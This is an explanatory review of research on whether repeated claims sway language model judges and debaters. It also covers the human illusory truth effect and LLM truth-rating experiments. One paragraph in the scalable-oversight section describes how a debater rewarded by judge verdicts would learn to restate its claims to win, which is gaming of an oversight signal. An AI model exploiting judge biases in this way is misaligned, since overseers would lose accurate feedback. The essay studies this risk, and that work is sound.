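# Does repetition sway language model judges, debaters and self-evaluators?

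## What the question is, and when repetition counts as evidence

Language models now routinely grade the work of other language models. A *language model judge* is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. Suppose such a judge reads a debate about a short story it has not seen. One debater argues that the captain sabotaged the ship, and the other argues that the engineer did. The debater who blames the engineer falsely states once that only the engineer had a key to the engine room. A fresh copy of the judge then reads the same debate, except that the false sentence appears four times. If the second copy leans further towards blaming the engineer, the difference is due to repetition alone.

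A *repetition effect* is a change in a judgement when a claim is repeated without new evidence. One example in people is the illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer than new ones. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) distinguishes this from the mere exposure effect, a rise in liking or other ratings that comes from familiarity and isn't specific to truth. It is less clear whether language models show similar effects when they grade answers, judge debates, argue a side or assess their own work. A repetition effect isn't always a mistake, because a repeated claim sometimes deserves more belief.

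### How a language model judge gives a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setups for language model judges. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer.

Either way the verdict is text, and a language model produces text by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A judge that must reply with a digit from 1 to 9 therefore gives each digit a probability. The score can be the most likely digit, or the average of all the digits weighted by their probabilities. With 60% on 7 and 40% on 4, the first method gives 7 and the second 5.8. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025)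 compared the two methods against human preferences and found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that scores built from the whole distribution usually beat a single decoded score. For a choice between two answers, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", rescaled them to sum to one, and treated the result as the judge's confidence.

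This matters for repetition because a judge's probability can change without changing its verdict. Stating a claim four times might raise a judge's probability for it from 55% to 70% and leave the verdict alone, or raise it from 45% to 55% and reverse the verdict. The *flip rate*, the share of cases in which added text reverses a model's answer, counts only the second shift, even though it is smaller. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option and write no text. Under several irrelevant cues, such as a fake citation or a claimed majority, the median model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts, about as often as its verdict flipped.

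Asking a judge for an explanation before a score also changes the effects an experimenter can observe. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short explanation before scoring single answers, the average spread of its score distribution on one benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that explains first may thus show an all-or-nothing response to repetition, while the same judge would show a modest shift if it answered directly.

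### Debate, consultancy and self-evaluation

Much of the interest in these judges comes from *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot fully check. Developers train models partly on human feedback, which works only to the extent that the feedback is accurate. A supervisor who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one will reward whichever looks right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as enabling a weaker judge to supply a training signal for a highly capable system.

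*Debate* is one proposal for getting such a signal, in which two models argue opposite answers before a judge who knows less. In the version that Khan and colleagues ran, both debaters could read a science-fiction story of several thousand words and the judge could not. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously in each of three rounds, after reading everything from earlier rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer. In *consultancy*, the one-sided comparison, a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The experimenters run it once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, so the judge starts from even odds. Consultancy seems more vulnerable to repetition, since no opponent can point out that a sentence has already come up three times.

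The eventual supervisor may well be a person, but most of these experiments use weaker language models instead because they are cheap. Kenton and colleagues used about five million model calls across nine tasks. They tested finished models and did not train any on the verdicts, although debate is meant for training. If developers turn verdicts into rewards, small biases will matter more than in a one-off test, because training reinforces whatever wins. A debater that gains a point or two by restating its claim would learn to restate it. If the reward were the probability the judge assigned to the debater's answer, even a shift too small to change any verdict would affect training.

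*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) raises a milder worry about judges that discuss a case as a group. It suggests that the group can anchor on an argument that comes early and keeps recurring, organising its discussion around that argument and no longer re-examining the criteria. This is a conjecture about why such discussions made judgements less robust. The paper gives example cases but does not measure repetition itself.

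*Self-evaluation* is a model's assessment of its own answer, given as a verdict, a score or a stated confidence. A typical prompt, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), shows the model a question, four options and its own earlier answer, and asks for one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt itself involves repetition in a small way, because it includes the answer the model already gave.

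### Why copies might move a language model at all

Psychologists usually explain the human effect by saying that familiar sentences are easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. Repetition could affect a language model without any feeling of ease. Language models tend to give higher probability to text already in their *context*, which is all the text a model has before it when it produces an output. This tendency is called *in-context copying*. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) fed the sentence "Answer is A" repeatedly to LLaMA-7B, a small open model of the time, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Sequences of random words showed the same pattern after ten repeats, so the effect does not depend on meaning. Yan, Xu and colleagues traced the effect to repetition in ordinary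 writing. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again, and a model learns this pattern by learning to predict such text. Part of the mechanism is an *induction head*, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as a component that searches the context for earlier instances of the current token, attends to whatever came next, and raises the probability of the same continuation. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes these heads as a central copying mechanism.

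Copying is a fairly weak reason to look for repetition effects in judges, because it makes a model more likely to write a sentence, which is different from judging it true. The judge in the ship debate ends by writing a single letter, A or B. If "so the answer is B" appears four times, the context contains that letter four times, and the judge could copy it. The sentence about the key doesn't contain the letter, so any effect of repeating it has to come through how the model interprets the story.

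### What a sound judge would do

Bayes' rule gives the standard. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before it × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the report favours the claim. If a claim starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and a report is three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, one report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second report from someone who looked independently multiplies the odds by three again, giving 9 to 1, or 90%. A third independent report gives 27 to 1, or 96.4%.

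Now suppose the second and third reports are copies of the first. The second multiplication has to use the probability of the second report *given that the first exists*. A copy is equally likely to appear whether the original was right or wrong, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. After all three reports, a sound judge should still be at 75%, as it was after the first. A judge that treated the four statements in the ship debate as four independent reports of this strength would arrive at 98.8%.

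Partial dependence falls in between. Suppose each source, when it checks for itself, reports the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. The second source copies the first half the time and checks the other half. Once the first source has reported the claim, the second will also report it 80% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false. The ratio is 4/3, so the second report should raise the judge's confidence from 75% to 80%.

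Repetition can be evidence, depending on how the repeated statement came about. A second source that checked the claim adds support even if it uses the same words, and so does an editor who reprints only what she has verified. A witness who holds firm under questioning also adds support, provided that mistaken or lying witnesses give way more often than truthful ones. If truthful witnesses hold firm 90% of the time and the others 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the judge's confidence from 75% to about 82%.

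A debater is instructed to defend its answer, so it will assert and repeat that answer whether or not it is true. Even the first bare assertion is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A sound judge is moved only by the content of the debater's case, such as a verified quotation or an argument that would be hard to make for the false side. In what Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy, by contrast, the model argues for the answer it would itself have given. There its choice of side is evidence, and the more accurate the model, the stronger that evidence. Repeating the answer adds no further evidence.

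Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide a direct comparison with this standard in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. They gave six models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a question followed by an assertion of an answer other than the model's own, repeated word for word up to 1,000 times. They tracked the gap between the model's preference for the asserted answer and its preference for the original one. If models treated each copy as a new report, this gap would grow linearly without limit. In a sound judge, it would jump at most once, at the first copy. Instead, the gap moved for a while and then levelled off. Hu and colleagues prove that it must level off in an idealised model with unlimited context. The main reason is that attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text, takes a weighted average, and further copies of the same block move an average towards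 a fixed value, whereas they would keep increasing a sum.

The gap settles at different levels depending on the question and the model. Some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many copies, and some never. The late flips are the hardest to justify, because a judge that the first copy didn't persuade has no reason to be persuaded by a later one. These are small models answering questions rather than judging debates, so the shape of the curve is more likely to hold for current judges than the specific levels are.

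### Four things that tests often mix

Experimenters usually repeat a claim in ways that also change other things about the text.

| What changes | In the ship debate | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The sentence about the key appears four times, word for word | Filler of the same length in place of the extra copies |
| Paraphrase | The claim comes back in three new wordings | The same number of word-for-word copies |
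| Added length | The speech gets longer and the case no stronger | The original, shorter speech |
| Apparent agreement among sources | Four crew members each seem to say it | The same four statements from one crew member |

In an early test, Zheng and colleagues took answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and placed the reworded list in front of the original. A judge that prefers the resulting answer may be responding to the repetition or to the added length, and the test can't separate the two. Khan and colleagues set strict word limits after finding that their judges favoured longer arguments, but under a word limit every repeated sentence takes the place of a new one.

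Repeating a prompt exactly can also improve a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to belief. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models each whole prompt twice in a row. With step-by-step reasoning off, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The benefit nearly vanished when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. The researchers attribute the benefit to the models reading from left to right, which means that only in the second copy can every word draw on the entire question. A judge that reads one debater's speech twice may therefore understand that speech better, which could look like credulity. Repeating both sides equally would be a sensible control.

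Length and apparent agreement can also affect judges differently. Lukassen and colleagues tested them separately, padding an answer in one condition and adding a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" in another. All five language model judges from 2026 judged a better answer less favorably once it was padded, and none showed a bias towards the claimed majority by the study's threshold. But five of the eight typed decision models followed the majority. A test that padded an answer and cited a majority at once would measure only the combined effect, and the two separate effects might well have opposite signs.

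Paraphrase is the hardest of the four to pin down, because people and models in real debates return to claims for good reasons. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, ran eight-turn debates among GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models, and scored each argument by its similarity to the closest earlier one. The scores tracked human labels of repetition only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2. The most similar pairs included empty restatements, but also rebuttals and refinements, which have to name the earlier claim to answer it. Removing every recurring claim from a transcript would therefore remove some of the argument too.

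## How repetition affects belief in people

Psychologists have measured how repetition affects belief since 1977, and their results give a human baseline for judging language models. In the first experiment, by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, participants rated how true plausible statements seemed. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Participants did the same in two later sessions, weeks apart, in which half of the statements were repeated and half were new. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, as much for false statements as for true ones.

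Most later experiments follow a plan that Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) describe in *The Trajectory of Truth*. Participants first read a list of statements, often during a task unrelated to truth, such as sorting them by topic. Immediately afterward, or up to several weeks later, they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first list with new ones. The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Researchers pick statements that few people know to be true or false, and they usually swap the lists so that each statement is repeated for some participants and new for others. A statement that sounds plausible then raises both averages equally.

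Under Bayes' rule, repeated and new statements should get the same ratings on average. Half of the statements on Henderson and colleagues' first list were true and half were false, so being on the list was no evidence that a statement was true. The participants didn't know this, and some might have trusted the researchers to show them mostly true statements. But that trust should have raised the ratings of new statements just as much, because they came from the same researchers.

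### How large the effect is

The most complete estimate comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

The statistic g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, with a slight adjustment for small samples. A g of 0.37 means that repetition moves ratings by a little over a third of their usual spread. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, about what Henderson and colleagues observed, the shift would be half a point. That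 is enough to push an uncertain statement over the midpoint but wouldn't make an absurd one believable.

Small studies in this literature report larger effects than large ones, a pattern that arises when small studies with null results stay unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected their estimate for this by calculating the effect that a very precise study would find. They also had to fill in missing numbers, because 136 of the 366 effects lacked a standard deviation and 282 lacked the correlation between a person's ratings of old and new statements. The average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on the values they filled in.

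Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, catalogued the studies instead of doing the meta-analysis they had planned, because so many papers left out the necessary figures that they considered a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature impossible. According to Ye and colleagues, 96% of the studies in an earlier review reported a significant effect, which is high enough to suggest that some null results are missing. The effect's existence is much more certain than its exact size, especially since large preregistered experiments also find it.

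The average also hides big differences between conditions. These are some of the averages from Ye and colleagues:

| Condition | g | Effects pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Participants only read or hear the statements at first exposure | 0.47 | 73 |
| They do an unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 213 |
| They judge truth at first exposure | 0.10 | 78 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 309 |
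| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| No cue about truth | 0.43 | 287 |
| A cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| A cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Word-for-word repetition | 0.36 | 350 |
| Same meaning in new words | 0.63 | 16 |

Each row averages a group of studies, and the groups may also differ in other ways. When Ye and colleagues held the other conditions constant, the differences for the first task, for headlines and for false cues remained. The advantage of paraphrase over exact repetition was not statistically significant and is based on only 16 effects. Still, there is no evidence here that rewording a claim makes repetition less effective.

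The negative value for false cues means people rated a repeated statement as *less* true than a new one if they had earlier learned that it was false. Telling participants after the first phase which statements were false gave an effect of −1.12, marking the source as unreliable gave −0.73, and attaching a label such as "disputed" gave a near-zero 0.04. Each of these figures comes from 16 effects or fewer. A general warning that some statements may be false made no reliable difference, whether it came before the first reading or before the test, perhaps because it gives people nothing to remember about any particular statement.

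### More repetitions and longer delays

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or a few times, so they are a poor guide to a debate in which one claim may come up ten times. Hassan and Barber had participants rate how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which appeared many times over about an hour. A week later, the participants rated how true these statements and new ones were, from 1 to 6. The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 57.

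| Times shown in the first session | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first repetition, when participants rated a statement they had seen once in the first session, raised ratings most. In the second experiment, that single earlier showing added 0.62 points, and the next 26 showings together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the count adds about the same amount. The logarithm of the count did track people's ratings better than the count itself, with an average correlation of 0.56 against 0.47 in the second experiment. But a logarithm never stops rising, and no difference beyond nine showings was significant, so a curve that levels off completely would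 fit about as well. The curves for the small language models that Hu and colleagues tested also levelled off, although many unrelated processes have that shape.

More repetition can also reduce belief. Hassan and Barber discuss an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who placed the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one, three, five or seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. In their statistical model, repetition raised belief directly but also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered both their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim. People have reason to suspect this of a debater but not of a list of trivia, so the curve from trivia experiments may overstate what a debater gains from a tenth repetition.

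Delay weakens the effect. Henderson and colleagues had participants sort 64 trivia statements by topic. The participants then took four tests: immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. Each test contained 16 of the old statements and 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test. Across the 567 people in the analysis, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap shrank steadily:

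| Delay | Repeated | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Everyone took the tests in the same order, so growing experience with the task could explain part of the decline. But that experience would probably have changed ratings of new statements too, and those hardly moved. Ye and colleagues found no clear trend with delay across studies, but studies with different delays also tend to use different tasks, so testing the same people at each delay gives better evidence. The effect appeared in 85% of participants, who gave repeated statements a higher average rating than new ones. The immediate test is probably the closest human comparison for a language model judge, because the earlier statement is still in the model's context when it gives its verdict.

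### Why repetition makes statements seem truer

The most common explanation, mentioned earlier, is that people take ease of processing, or *processing fluency*, as a sign of truth. This may be reasonable in ordinary life, where true statements probably circulate more than any particular false one, but it is a mistake when the ease has another cause. If this explanation is right, anything that makes a sentence easier to process should make it seem truer, even without repetition. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which clear print and easily understood speech had that effect. The effect should also reverse if people learn to associate ease with falsehood, and Ye and colleagues cite a study in which it did.

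A second explanation is that familiarity makes people trust a statement more, whether they recognise it or only feel that they have met it somewhere. On this view, the effect depends on whether the statement *seems* old. In a 1979 experiment by Bacon, people gave higher truth ratings to statements that they wrongly believed they had seen before. Familiarity and fluency are hard to separate because each tends to produce the other and both fade with time.

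According to *referential theory*, people judge a statement true to the extent that the concepts in it, which the theory calls references, are coherently connected in memory. Reading that a giraffe's gestation lasts 425 days links the animal to the number, so the link already exists when the statement is read again. The theory predicts that a paraphrase will raise belief about as much as an exact copy, because it strengthens the same link, but that a sentence using the same words to make an incompatible claim will not. The results for paraphrase in Ye and colleagues' analysis fit this prediction. They also fit fluency theory, if the feeling of ease comes from grasping the meaning and not merely from recognising the words. Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a result of well-connected memories, in which case the two theories would describe different stages of one process.

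Testing how the effect changes over time rules out more explanations than testing these theories' other predictions. If people believed repeated statements because they had forgotten where they read them and credited them to a better source, the effect should grow as memory of the experiment faded. Henderson and colleagues found that it shrank. Their result also counts against a refinement of fluency theory in which people discount the feeling of ease when its cause is obvious, because the effect was largest immediately after reading, when the cause is most obvious.

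Some of the effect may come from an explicit belief that repeated things tend to be true. Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2024), in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, describe earlier experiments in which people rated statements they had never read as truer after merely being told that the statements were repeated. Neither easier processing nor memory of the statements could explain that result. Participants may have guessed what the experimenter wanted, although paying people for accurate answers has not removed the effect.

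### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised participants' truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what they knew. For decades most researchers had assumed that repetition works only where people are unsure. Under that assumption, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean should not come to believe that it is the Atlantic after reading so twice.

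They went on to ask which comes first, knowledge or fluency, by comparing two simple models of how a person answers "true" or "false". Each model has three probabilities: K, that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge; F, that the statement feels fluent enough to accept; and G, that the person guesses "true" when nothing else settles the matter. For a false statement, the models give:

fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

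knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

The difference is large for statements that most people know are false. Suppose K is 0.9 and G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. Acceptance of the false statement then rises from 5% to 24% if fluency comes first, but only from 5% to 6% if knowledge comes first. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, which suggests that people often accept a familiar sentence without checking it against what they know.

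A paper published in December 2025, *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, disputes this conclusion. It identifies two flaws in the original knowledge-first model. Fluency and guessing led to the same answers in that model, so the data could not determine their separate values. The model also assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally well for true and false statements, although recognising a true sentence is probably easier than recalling the fact that refutes a false one. When both flaws were corrected, neither model clearly outperformed the other across seven existing data sets.

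The researchers then ran an experiment for which the two models predict different results. The 198 participants judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods that almost nobody would accept. The standardised effect of repetition was 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The repaired knowledge-first model fitted these results well, while the fluency-first model fitted them badly. In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. A useful hint, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", made them much better at telling true from false, but it did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, but its fit was poor.

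These results show that knowledge can reduce the effect, but not that it fully protects people, since even the implausible falsehoods gained a little from repetition. A third model is also possible, in which repetition multiplies the *odds* that a person assigns to a statement by a fixed factor and knowledge sets the starting point. A factor of 1.5 would raise the probability of one statement from 50% to 60%, and that of another from 5% to only about 7%. The effect would look weaker for well-known falsehoods even though repetition multiplied the odds by the same factor.

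Strong opinions don't remove the effect either. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people who accept climate science claims typical of climate scientists and of sceptics, then had them rate old and new claims 15 minutes later. Having read a sceptical claim once before raised its rating by about 0.5 points on a six-point scale in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. New sceptical claims were rated 0.7 and 0.85 points below new scientific ones, so a single repetition closed roughly 70% of the gap, though this share is uncertain because the second experiment used only four claims of each type. Repetition raised ratings of the scientific claims by a similar amount, so participants still rated those claims higher when they had seen both types equally often.

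### Judging accuracy on first reading

The best-supported way to weaken the effect is to have people judge whether a statement is true when they first meet it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 statements about invented products, most labelled as advertising or as the result of a scientific study. After doing a few sums, they rated the truth of those statements and of 60 new ones. They rated the repeated statements as truer, and neither the label nor the overall share of advertising made a significant difference. The only change in the second experiment, with 519 new participants, was that people rated the truth of each statement as they first read it. The difference between repeated and new statements disappeared.

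Bell and colleagues think that a person who judges a statement stores something like a "true" or "false" tag with it in memory and later retrieves that tag instead of relying on fluency. A result from the second experiment supports this: statements with an advertising label still got slightly lower ratings at the test, which suggests that some of the earlier doubts had lasted. But people might instead remember their first rating and try to be consistent with it, which would remove the effect of repetition on the second rating without making anyone a better judge of truth.

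The protection also seems short-lived. In an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, the effect returned when people were tested a week later, presumably because they had forgotten their first judgements. A judge who decides straight after reading a debate does not face that delay, so might benefit from assessing each claim when it first appears, before the debaters repeat it.

People are bad at predicting how much repetition will affect their own beliefs. Mattavelli and colleagues asked 203 people to imagine the standard experiment and predict what percentage of repeated and new statements they would call true. Two days later, the same people took part in a real version. They had expected repetition to have some influence but underestimated it, more so for themselves than for other people. Their predictions for themselves were almost unrelated to how strongly repetition affected them,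 with a correlation of 0.05.

The contrast between self and others was clearest when Mattavelli and colleagues pooled the first predictions of 463 people from three experiments. Those predicting their own answers expected repetition to add about 4 percentage points, while those predicting someone else's expected it to add 13. Human judges' own reports of whether repetition swayed them would therefore be weak evidence of whether it did.

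### Several experts, or one expert several times

The experiments described so far repeated statements without adding new sources. Outside the laboratory, people often hear a claim again from others, and it matters whether those others checked it themselves or copied it. In a 2019 experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, participants read several news articles in favour of a claim, such as that a new tax policy would help the economy. Some participants read articles that each cited a different expert, and others read articles that all cited the same one. Both sets of articles raised confidence in the claim, and participants did not distinguish between them. The researchers called this the *illusion of consensus*.

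*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reviews later experiments, which had more mixed results. Alister and colleagues found a small average preference for independent experts, which came from the 23% of participants who consistently favoured them. In another experiment, people distinguished independent sources from non-independent ones only when the researchers strongly emphasised the independence.

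Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that three or four articles were too few for the difference to show. Their 132 participants read mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, first one in favour and one against, then three more rounds of three posts in favour. One group saw a different expert in every post, while the other saw the same expert in every favourable post, with new wording and a new media outlet each time. After each round, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the crops were a good idea.

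Both groups grew more confident after the first three additional posts. Confidence then kept rising in the group that saw different experts but stayed flat in the group that saw the same expert. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts *against* the crops, showed the same pattern with stronger statistical support.

The flat stretch is close to what Bayes' rule requires for copies, but the first rise is not. The group with one expert had already read that expert's opinion before the three rounds began, so the next three posts repeated an endorsement they had already counted. They might have taken attention from several outlets as a sign that the expert was especially good, which is how participants explained their answers in earlier studies by members of the same team. That inference is reasonable if outlets choose their experts carefully, but the posts gave no indication that they did.

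These experiments may also make people look more discerning than they are. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded participants who failed a memory check on the experts' names, including anyone in the one-expert group who picked out more than two. The check ensured that participants had noticed the sources, but it also removed those who mistook one voice for many, and that mistake is the illusion of consensus. Every post also named its expert. A reader who meets the same claim reworded and without a name would be much less likely to recognise it as a copy.

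## Language models rating repeated statements for truth

The standard test of the illusory truth effect can be run on a language model with few changes. One team did this in 2023 and another in 2026. The test involves no debaters or competing arguments, so it isolates the effect of repetition better than a debate could.

### People and GPT-3 on the same task

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 1,000 people in the UK and 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The result is mainly of historical interest, but the 2026 experiment reuses the study's statements and way of measuring the effect.

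The researchers wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" and "Death Metal is very popular in Finland". Each participant rated 32 of them, then a second set of 32, half of which came from the first set. Each rating was on a 1-to-6 scale for truth, interest, importance, or sentiment (from "very sad" to "very cheerful"). Some repeated statements therefore got an interest rating first and a truth rating later, while others got a truth rating both times.

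People could remember the first round, but GPT-3 kept nothing from one prompt to the next. Griffin and colleagues therefore began the second prompt with a recap of the earlier statements and the model's rating of each. For example, they told the model that it had earlier rated the interest of "Most frogs are green" as "quite uninteresting".

To measure the effect, the researchers took each statement's average rating when it was new, *r*, and its average when it had appeared before, *r′*. They then fitted a straight line through the 100 pairs:

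r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The *offset* is the change for a statement that starts at 3.5, the middle of the scale. The *tilt* describes how the change depends on the starting point. A tilt of zero means every statement moves by the same amount, and a negative tilt means low-rated statements gain more than high-rated ones.

For truth ratings that followed a rating on another scale, GPT-3 had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18. A statement that GPT-3 rated 2 when new would therefore rise to

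2 + 0.54 − 0.18 × (2 − 3.5) = 2.81

and one that it rated 5 would rise to only 5.27. The people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, which takes a rating of 2 to about 2.5 and leaves a rating of 5 almost unchanged. GPT-3's offset was twice as large, but the two 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.22 to 0.95 for GPT-3 and 0.12 to 0.39 for people), so the model may not have been more susceptible.

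The other three scales help to separate illusory truth from mere exposure, which should raise ratings of interest, importance and cheerfulness along with truth. In both groups, Griffin and colleagues found a significant offset only on the truth scale. But GPT-3's sentiment and importance ratings both had a tilt of −0.19, with intervals that exclude zero, which means that earlier exposure drew extreme ratings towards the middle of the scale.

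When the first rating was also for truth, the offset disappeared (−0.07 for people and 0.00 for GPT-3). The result for people agrees with a 2020 finding by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh that rating statements for truth the first time prevents the effect. GPT-3 may have just copied its earlier truth rating, which was included in the recap. The GPT-3 estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.44, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

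A thousand simulated participants are also much less informative than a thousand people. They differed only in which statements they rated, on which scales and in what order, so adding more of them only measures one model more precisely. The choice of statements matters more, because GPT-3's response to repetition varied far more from statement to statement than people's did. Some of its initial ratings were also odd. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the maximum, while people gave it 2.0.

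Griffin and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be true at once. The network's internal activity might retain some trace of processing a statement before, much like fluency in people, and this trace might make the label "true" more likely. The model might also have learned the pattern from human writing, in which people often treat frequently repeated statements as true. Griffin and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as trained only on text, without human feedback, but Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes it as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that human graders would score highly. The graders' preferences could therefore also have caused the effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possible causes.

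### One claim in five news feeds

Three years later, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák adapted the test to newer models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*. They wanted to know whether language models can stand in for people in simulations of social media. A human-like bias would make a model more suitable for that purpose but less reliable as a judge.

The researchers told each model to act as a Twitter user and showed it five news feeds in turn, each with four tweets. One tweet appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model could reshare each tweet, comment on it or do nothing. In the same conversation, the researchers then asked the model to rate four claims from 1 to 7 on one of Griffin and colleagues' four scales. One claim came from the repeated tweet, and the other three were new.

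All the claims came from Griffin and colleagues' 100 statements, which are not available online, so they are unlikely to appear word for word in the models' training data. The researchers count 65 as false, 25 as true and 10 as matters of opinion. The repeated and new claims came from the same pool, so appearing in a feed was no evidence that a claim was true.

The experiment covered three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with roughly 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters) and GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The researchers ran the open models at two *temperatures*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and GPT-5-nano at one. With ten sets of feeds per statement and three runs of each set, they collected 336,000 ratings. These are the average differences between repeated and new claims, after a statistical adjustment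 for differences between statements and between feeds:

| Scale | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.977 | +1.012 | +0.097 | −0.041 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.607 | +1.184 | −0.149 | +0.003 (not significant) |
| Sentiment | +0.699 | +0.380 | −0.322 | −0.080 |
| Interest | +0.083 | +0.534 | −0.107 | −0.256 |

Repetition raised Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings by about one point. Henderson and colleagues found a smaller rise of 0.68 points in people tested immediately, but those people had seen each statement only once before. Llama's ratings rose by a tenth of a point, which is statistically significant because there are so many ratings but would rarely matter in practice.

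In a simple regression like Griffin and colleagues', GPT-5-nano's truth offset was −0.063, with an interval from −0.147 to 0.020. This null result is precise enough to rule out effects close to those in Gemma and Qwen, at least for claims near the middle of the scale. GPT-5-nano also rated repeated claims as slightly less interesting, which seems reasonable given that it had read the same tweet five times.

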